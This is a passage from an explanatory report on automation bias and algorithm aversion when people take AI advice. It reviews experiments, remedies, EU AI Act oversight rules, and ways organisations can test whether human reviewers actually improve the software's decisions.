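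Participants missed many of the errors mainly because they didn't know how to recognise them, rather than through lack of effort. They caught 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds).

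Five studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), provide better evidence that the effort of checking matters. Explanations of the AI's answer reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

### Believing that the machine knows better

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But the researchers could only measure attitudes, not assign them, so something else may explain the difference, such as the sceptics being better at reading tables.

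The design also favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70 per cent of wrong figures and 35 per cent of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60 per cent of wrong figures and 25 per cent of correct ones. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is right about 68 per cent of the time and the enthusiast about 66 per cent. If only one in ten is wrong, the enthusiast is right more often, by 73.5 per cent to 65.5.

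The clearest evidence that people's beliefs about an AI affect how much they follow it still comes from the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, in which people followed the same AI more when they read that it was more accurate. Beck's team tried to change beliefs through experience, by making the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this had no effect on how people treated the other seven. However, participants apparently got no feedback, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to think less of the AI.

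### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people resist bad advice in another way, by declining to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Some participants had no AI, while others could ask for the model's answer or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically.

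In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3 per cent. The drop was large in all five experiments, though the share of questions people declined without AI ranged from 17 to 44 per cent. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly and people with AI 9.2 per cent. The researchers measured confidence in one experiment, where it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

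In three of the experiments, randomly chosen participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The table shows how these incentives affected participants who had AI advice.

| | Right answers: no money at stake | Right answers: money at stake | "I don't know": no money at stake | "I don't know": money at stake |
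|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule explained once | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Rule repeated at every question | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Rule repeated, advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

Putting money at stake made people more accurate and, where asking the AI was optional, made them ask it less often. But people with AI still did much worse than people without it, who got 27 to 33 per cent right when money was at stake. In the experiment in the middle row, people with AI and money at stake answered about 76 per cent of questions wrongly, which works out to an average loss of six cents a question under the payment rule. Declining every question would have cost them nothing.

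This may have followed from what people believed rather than from carelessness. Under this rule, answering pays if they are more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they meant that as a probability, answering was the right choice given what they believed, and their mistake was to think the AI knew the films.

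#### What the choice of questions does to the inference

Deferring to the AI could still have been sensible even though it was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its error rate rules this out, but that would follow only if participants had known it was unreliable. They saw a fluent answer to a trivia question, and nobody told them that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. It also wasn't foolish to expect an AI to know such things. When the researchers tried the same questions on three newer models, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

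In the experiments, people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give up an answer they knew or would have guessed. But the 9 per cent reflects the questions as much as the people, because the same behaviour would have raised the score if the model had given correct answers about the films. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct.

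The drop may also be partly due to people avoiding effort. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", and someone who would have left a box blank can copy the AI's answer with little extra work.

### Is it anchoring?

Anchoring is the hardest cause to isolate, because an aid's answer is usually evidence as well as an anchor. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells gave some weight even to the detector's bad figures, and slightly more to its figures overall under time pressure. That could be anchoring, but someone who thought the detector was fairly good would do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which writing with a chatbot shifted people's own opinions towards those the model suggested. That could also be anchoring, or good arguments could have persuaded them.

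An anchor should influence people regardless of who supplies it, which fits the small effects of source labels on behaviour. But people would also treat the two sources alike if they thought both were equally good. A proper test would show people an answer, tell them the computer had picked it at random, and measure whether their own answers still moved towards it. None of the experiments on AI advice described here did this, so anchoring remains a plausible but unproven cause of automation bias.

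### Trusting yourself too much

Two of the economists who studied radiologists later tested AI advice on the public and again found that people relied on it too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and found out after each statement whether they had been right. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize.

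The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements it rated at 70 per cent were true, and participants knew this. They judged 73.5 per cent of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have scored by always following the AI.

The similar totals combine two opposite results. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, which was no help, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it gave a probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

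To find out why they didn't, the researchers compared people's judgements with and without the AI's probability and estimated how much weight they gave to each source. In the equation used for the radiologists, where an ideal reasoner gives both sources a weight of 1, these participants gave the AI 0.8 and their own information 1.6. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, that a person's own search makes a statement 65 per cent likely to be true, and that the AI gives it 30 per cent. Combining them correctly gives a probability of 44 per cent, so the person should answer "false". With the estimated weights, the calculation is

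0.8 × log(0.30/0.70) + 1.6 × log(0.65/0.35) = 0.31,

which is a probability of 58 per cent, and the person answers "true".

Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have added 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combines the two sources in the same way, and the researchers didn't plan this part of the analysis in advance. A simpler measure also suggests overconfidence, since 29 per cent of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true.

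The radiologists' main error was giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. That is a guess based on two groups who did different tasks.

#### Less checking, but not too much trust

The fact-checkers also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50 per cent. This was mostly sensible, although it resembles the complacency that researchers on automation bias worry about. If the AI is 95 per cent sure, a perfect check raises the expected payment for a correct answer by at most 5 per cent of 35 cents, or 1.75 cents, compared with up to 17.5 cents if the AI is at 50 per cent.

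Checking less did little harm overall. It made people's own information noticeably worse only for statements that the AI rated below 25 per cent. People can therefore check less because of an AI and still give its advice too little weight. The fact-checkers who used no outside source were the most overconfident.

Self-doubt could help explain why people deferred so readily on the film questions and so reluctantly when fact-checking. People who answered the film questions without AI had little confidence in their answers, whereas the fact-checkers could look things up and form an opinion. Self-doubt would also explain why people who did badly in the aircraft practice rounds switched more often. But the fact-checkers also had honest probabilities and feedback, which the film participants lacked, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate self-doubt. A better test changes people's opinion of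 their own skill while keeping the advice the same. The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* did this, and it had opposite effects on people who had overrated and underrated themselves.

### Remedies and both kinds of error

A remedy that stops people from accepting wrong advice may also make them reject good advice. In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues measured both effects for a written explanation and for decomposed advice, which showed one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, beside the overall verdict. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a third remedy, hiding the AI's wrong predictions from clinicians. The table compares these with the other remedies.

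| Remedy | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice (*AI Watchdog*) | Less in single decisions, with exceptions | Unclear |
| Rejecting without having to supply the right answer (Beck and colleagues) | Less | **More** |
| Explanations (Mishra and colleagues) | 60.0% → 62.3%, could be chance | 30.1% → 25.4% |
| Decomposed advice (Mishra and colleagues) | 58.1% → 64.2% | 30.2% → 25.3% |
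| Money for each right answer (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Less | Not measurable |
| Bonus for the top tenth (Beck and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hiding wrong predictions (Jabbour and colleagues) | Less | Unclear, but more missed treatments |

Whether a trade between the two errors is worthwhile depends on the aid. If the aid is right with probability q, and a remedy raises acceptance of correct advice by c percentage points and of wrong advice by w points, accuracy changes by

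qc − (1 − q)w.

Decomposed advice raised acceptance of correct verdicts by 4.9 percentage points and of wrong ones by 6.1. The AI was right about 75 per cent of the cars, so accuracy rose by 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. If the AI had been right less than about 55 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy.

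The formula also shows that simply telling people to be more sceptical can make them less accurate. If the aid is right nine times in ten and a warning cuts acceptance of all its advice by five percentage points, accuracy falls by four points, even though over-reliance has gone down.

#### Answering first

"Cognitive forcing" methods interrupt automatic acceptance, such as by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, or by making them consider why the AI might be wrong. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The methods that work best also tend to annoy people, according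 to research reviewed in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

People who answer before seeing advice may also over-rely on it less partly because they are generally reluctant to change their answers. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants judged hotel reviews before seeing the advice and mostly kept their answers. No group saw the advice from the start, so it is unclear how much of this was due to answering first.

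#### Explanations and decomposed advice

In the used-car experiment, explanations made people follow the AI's correct verdicts more often, and people made slightly more right decisions overall. There was no sign that they got better at spotting wrong verdicts. The explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave no new evidence about the car.

Decomposed advice, which gave separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, was meant to warn people when the two disagreed, but it changed behaviour only when they agreed. People then followed correct advice more often (80 per cent of the time, up from 71) and overruled wrong advice less often (25 per cent, down from 37.5). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants had no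 way of knowing that, and in a real system disagreement might well be a sign of error.

Material that people can check for themselves seems more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. In Warren's fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants regularly opened the evidence behind an AI's verdict. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

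Showing the AI's confidence might also reduce both errors. It did in *Engaging with AI* (2025), where written and visual explanations made no significant difference. However, Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays as having no effect.

#### Paying for accuracy

Money helped with the film questions but not with the emissions tables. One reason may be the size and certainty of the reward. The film participants gained or lost money on every answer, while the emissions participants could win 75 pence only by finishing in the top tenth. Beck's team also suspects that people were already doing their best and that the task was hard. A reward can make people try harder without giving them knowledge of accounting rules.

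The film experiments included almost no good advice, so they can't show whether payment makes people reject it. Anything that made people more suspicious would have raised their accuracy. A fair test would use the same payment rule with an AI that is usually right. If payment raised accuracy there too, it would be making people more careful and not just more distrustful.

#### Showing advice only in selected cases

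Software could hide its least reliable predictions so that people can't follow them when they're wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition. When the AI hid a prediction, the screen said that the model "defers to you".

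For conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent of the time when they saw its prediction. Hiding the prediction partly restored their accuracy. But clinicians then left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

When the AI showed no prediction, the clinicians may have assumed that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error. If so, the instructions didn't prevent it, because every clinician had ticked a box confirming that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative. Tiredness may also have contributed, since they all did the cases without AI first. The test also favored the software, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a hospital's system would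 have to guess which of its predictions were wrong.

The economists' fact-checking experiment tested a more radical version, in which the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. In a second stage, each participant worked under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
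| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by about 2.6 points, because people could no longer overrule it when it was probably right. Showing people the AI's probability in the remaining cases added almost nothing. This arrangement reduces under-reliance by removing the human check, so nobody can catch the AI's confident errors. It suits tasks where every error counts equally, as in this experiment, better than tasks where a confident mistake could kill someone.

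Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of using a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which judged 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly by itself. Under the best division of labour, people would decide about 14 per cent of the statements, and accuracy would rise only to 86.7 per cent. If people saw the model's probability and then made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024, but people used to a model that is rarely wrong might overrule it less and catch fewer of its mistakes.

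## Do the results carry over to decisions at work?

Most of the experiments described so far were short and affected nobody except the participants. At work, people may use the same software for years, answer to an employer, and decide whether a stranger gets a loan or a biopsy. Some of these differences should make people follow wrong advice more often than in a survey, and others less often. So there is no simple way to adjust a survey's over-reliance rate to get the rate in an office or hospital.

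### What a short survey leaves out

Real stakes should lower over-reliance because they give people a reason to check, but the evidence for this is modest. In the film experiments, putting money on each answer made people with AI more accurate, but they still did worse than people without AI. Stakes also can't help people who are already trying as hard as they can. A bonus for accuracy didn't change the main results for radiologists.

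Responsibility could raise or lower over-reliance, depending on what people have to answer for. People who must justify a wrong diagnosis have a reason to check the software, but if they must justify departing from procedure, they have a reason to follow its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. A reviewer may therefore expect less blame for letting a wrong recommendation stand than for overruling a correct one.

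Loyalty to an employer may have a similar effect. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 human resources (HR) and banking professionals who had taken part in a large experiment for the European Commission. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. That could make them slow to question software whose advice suits the company, although interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common this attitude is.

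Colleagues could also affect how much people rely on AI. A second opinion can expose a mistake, but people may check less carefully if they expect someone else to do it. None of the experiments described here involved working teams. The nearest evidence comes from Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of AI advisers, where people followed unanimous advice far more often than split advice, whether it was right or wrong. If colleagues have the same effect as extra advisers, a colleague who disagrees with the software would reduce over-reliance, and one who agrees with the software would increase it.

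Long experience with one system probably increases over-reliance if the system is good. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera, who reported in 2016 that people consistently made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Seeing the system fail can have the opposite effect, as it did for Dietvorst's participants, but people at work may never learn that it failed. The Commission's interviewees complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and a recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

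Realistic error rates should also raise the over-reliance rate but reduce the harm. People would probably check a better aid less than the one in the aircraft task and accept a larger share of its errors, but it would make fewer of them. Suppose people's first answers are right 53 per cent of the time, and their over-reliance rate doubles from 40 to 80 per cent when the aid's error rate falls from 50 to 5 per cent. Wrong advice would then mislead them in 2.1 per cent of rounds (0.05 × 0.53 × 0.8), down from 10.6 per cent (0.5 × 0.53 × 0.4).

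### Do unmotivated participants inflate the results?

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to work out why studies of explainable AI, which gives users reasons for its output, contradict each other. They report that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Their breakdown by type of participant adds up to ten studies that found the bias, because the list of nine names one study twice and leaves out two others.

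| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, task they had no stake in | 5 | 0 |
| People with expertise, task outside their normal work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts, task like their real work | 3 | 4 |

The three studies that found the bias in experts doing familiar work had much weaker evidence for it. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a major cause of the bias in the other studies was that participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

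The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, and judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. They earn more by finishing quickly, and when the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, accepting it is the quickest way to finish. Suppose that one participant in five accepts all the advice to save time, and the rest accept a quarter of the wrong advice. The measured over-reliance rate would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40 per cent, although the rate among people who are paying attention is only 25 per cent. In experiments that ask for an answer before showing the AI's, haste may instead lower the measured rate, because keeping the first answer is quickest.

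The pattern in the table would be fairly unlikely by chance. If the four studies without automation bias were scattered at random among all 14, the probability that all four would fall among the seven with experts doing familiar work is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (14 × 13 × 12 × 11) = 3.5 per cent.

But Ziadeh and Knoche sorted the studies to explain results they already knew, which makes it easier to find a pattern. The count is also fragile. If one of the four belonged in another row, the probability of a pattern at least as strong arising by chance would be 17 per cent.

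Even a well-established pattern wouldn't prove that motivation is the cause. Experts care more about a familiar task, but they also know more about it. In most of the studies that found automation bias, participants also had to make predictions from incomplete data, which is harder than judging the present. Experts are hard to recruit, so studies of them are often small, and a finding of "no automation bias" may mean only that there were too few participants to detect it. Researchers could isolate motivation by giving the same professionals the same task with and without something at stake.

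### HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany

The Commission's experiment avoided some of these problems by testing professionals and paying them for good decisions. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added numbers for five minutes and played a trust game, in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

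In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. HR staff chose which applicant to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose which one to lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" AI used both, favouring men strongly and Germans mildly. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

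The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they rarely followed either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the AI for one pair in ten and chose at random for the rest would have the same rate.

The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that the overseers were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was fair. Both statements are accurate, but someone who reads only the second could easily think the overseers usually followed biased advice.

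Ignoring the AI cost the professionals money, as the table shows.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: repaid per 100 units lent | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| The same, had they followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| HR staff: sums done by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| The same, had they followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the experiment, concludes that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

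That fits the payoffs, but the researchers built the AI from data on the 528 applicants and then used it to grade the same people, which gave it an unusual advantage. They acknowledge that they had no separate test set and may have overestimated how well their models would work on new cases. A professional who doubted that age and income could predict how fast someone adds was probably right to be sceptical, even though following the AI would have raised their payoff in this experiment.

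People rarely followed the AI's advice, but it still affected whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, and with the fair AI this preference disappeared. The generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians. The team describes the effect on women inconsistently, in one place as less discrimination against men and in another as new discrimination against women.

#### Did the two countries differ?

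There is no clear evidence that Italians and Germans relied on the AI differently. When people rated their own reliance on a four-point scale, Germans averaged 2.6 in banking and 2.9 in HR, and Italians averaged 2.5 and 2.8, with no significant difference between the countries. These ratings are a poor measure of behaviour, though, because people who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its grades.

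The 55 per cent figure pools both countries. Gaudeul and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the generic AI's preference for Germans affected one nationality more. Their analysis by country shows a larger shift among Italians, who had shown no bias against Italian applicants without AI, but in the next part of the report they write that the AI influenced Germans more.

### How laws and declarations use the concept

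The EU's AI Act makes automation bias a legal concept. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware that they may follow its output automatically or too readily. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

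This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, so this date covers real versions of the Commission's hiring and lending tasks.
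- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation also relaxed a related training duty, so companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

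Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not change what people do. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew that one alert was not enough to diagnose a fire. In the Commission's experiment, people who had read that their AI might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as people with the fair AI followed theirs. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that the requirement will be hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case.

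The article also mentions only one of the two errors. It lets people overrule the system but doesn't mention that they may do so too often, which was the more harmful mistake in the Commission's experiment.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum. The second check helps more when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently accepts 40 per cent of false matches, both accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, but if they wrongly accept the same matches, the figure stays at 40 per cent.

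Kahn and colleagues quote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The evidence that such training works is thin, because the comparison of cadets with the public couldn't show that training caused the difference between the two groups.

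The other text is a provisional draft from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025. It includes measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft was not binding, but its wording is the most demanding of the three, because a state can't detect the bias without measuring what its operators do.

### Is a human reviewer a reliable safeguard?

A reviewer makes decisions more accurate only by correcting more of the software's errors than they introduce. In a task with two options, suppose that the software is right with probability q, and that the reviewer overrules a share u of its correct answers and a share v of its wrong ones. Review raises accuracy if (1 − q)v is greater than qu, which means that

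v / u > q / (1 − q).

| Software's accuracy | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overrule a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Few participants in these experiments could meet the higher standards. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right about 75 per cent of the time. To match that accuracy, people needed to be 3 times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a correct one, but they were only 1.4 times as likely. Their decisions were right about 64 per cent of the time, so the AI would have done better alone.

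Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For the used cars, review would still have been worthwhile if accepting a wrong verdict did more than about twice as much harm as overruling a right one. When the software's mistake could kill someone, a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the dangerous mistakes.

Many experiments also remove one of the reviewer's main advantages by giving the person and the software the same information. The Commission's interviewees thought they added value by judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities that the AI couldn't assess. They may have overrated this ability, but extra information can help. Radiologists who saw a patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use, made smaller errors on average.

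There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person in a decision. TechDispatch (2025), in an issue on human oversight, describes human involvement as a safeguard for fundamental rights, one that people increasingly see as necessary. A person can hear an appeal and take responsibility for a refusal, even if they don't make the original decision more accurate.

The experiments don't support treating a reviewer as a safeguard merely because that person can reject the software's recommendations. They also don't show that review is useless, because its value depends on the software, the reviewer and how serious each error would be.

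### Testing oversight in each deployment

Because these conditions vary, an organisation needs to test its own staff with its own software. It is also better placed to do so than most researchers, because it already has its own hiring data. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, a senior author of a laboratory experiment on hiring, says in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

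Before introducing the software, the organisation could give staff a set of past cases with known answers, and randomly choose which cases come with the software's advice. Comparing decisions made with and without the advice would show whether it improves them. Some cases should contain problems that the software missed, to measure omission errors as well as commission errors.

Ordinary use produces too few informative cases to measure over-reliance quickly. To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points either way, a tester needs up to

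1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96

cases in which the advice is wrong and the reviewer would have been right alone. If the software errs in 5 per cent of cases, and reviewers alone would get 80 per cent of those right, such a case turns up once in 25. The tester would need about 2,400 ordinary cases, but only 120 past cases with deliberately wrong advice. More would be necessary if a few reviewers handled them all, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

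Mixing test cases with planted errors into the normal workload would show how people behave when they are busy and don't know which cases are tests. The tests must not affect real patients or applicants, and the planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. The errors should also be rare, or staff may start to distrust a system that is normally reliable.

Counting how often staff overrule the software doesn't show whether they are checking its recommendations. If they rarely overrule it, they may be approving everything without looking, or the software may nearly always be right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations let users explain why they overruled the AI, give them data on their own performance and biases, and monitor the decisions that people and AI reach together.

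Hiring and lending need a different kind of test, because nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have turned out. An employer could give reviewers pairs of invented applications that differ only in gender or nationality, with the software's grades attached, and compare the final decisions. That would reveal discrimination by the software and the reviewer together, even if tests of the software alone had found none.
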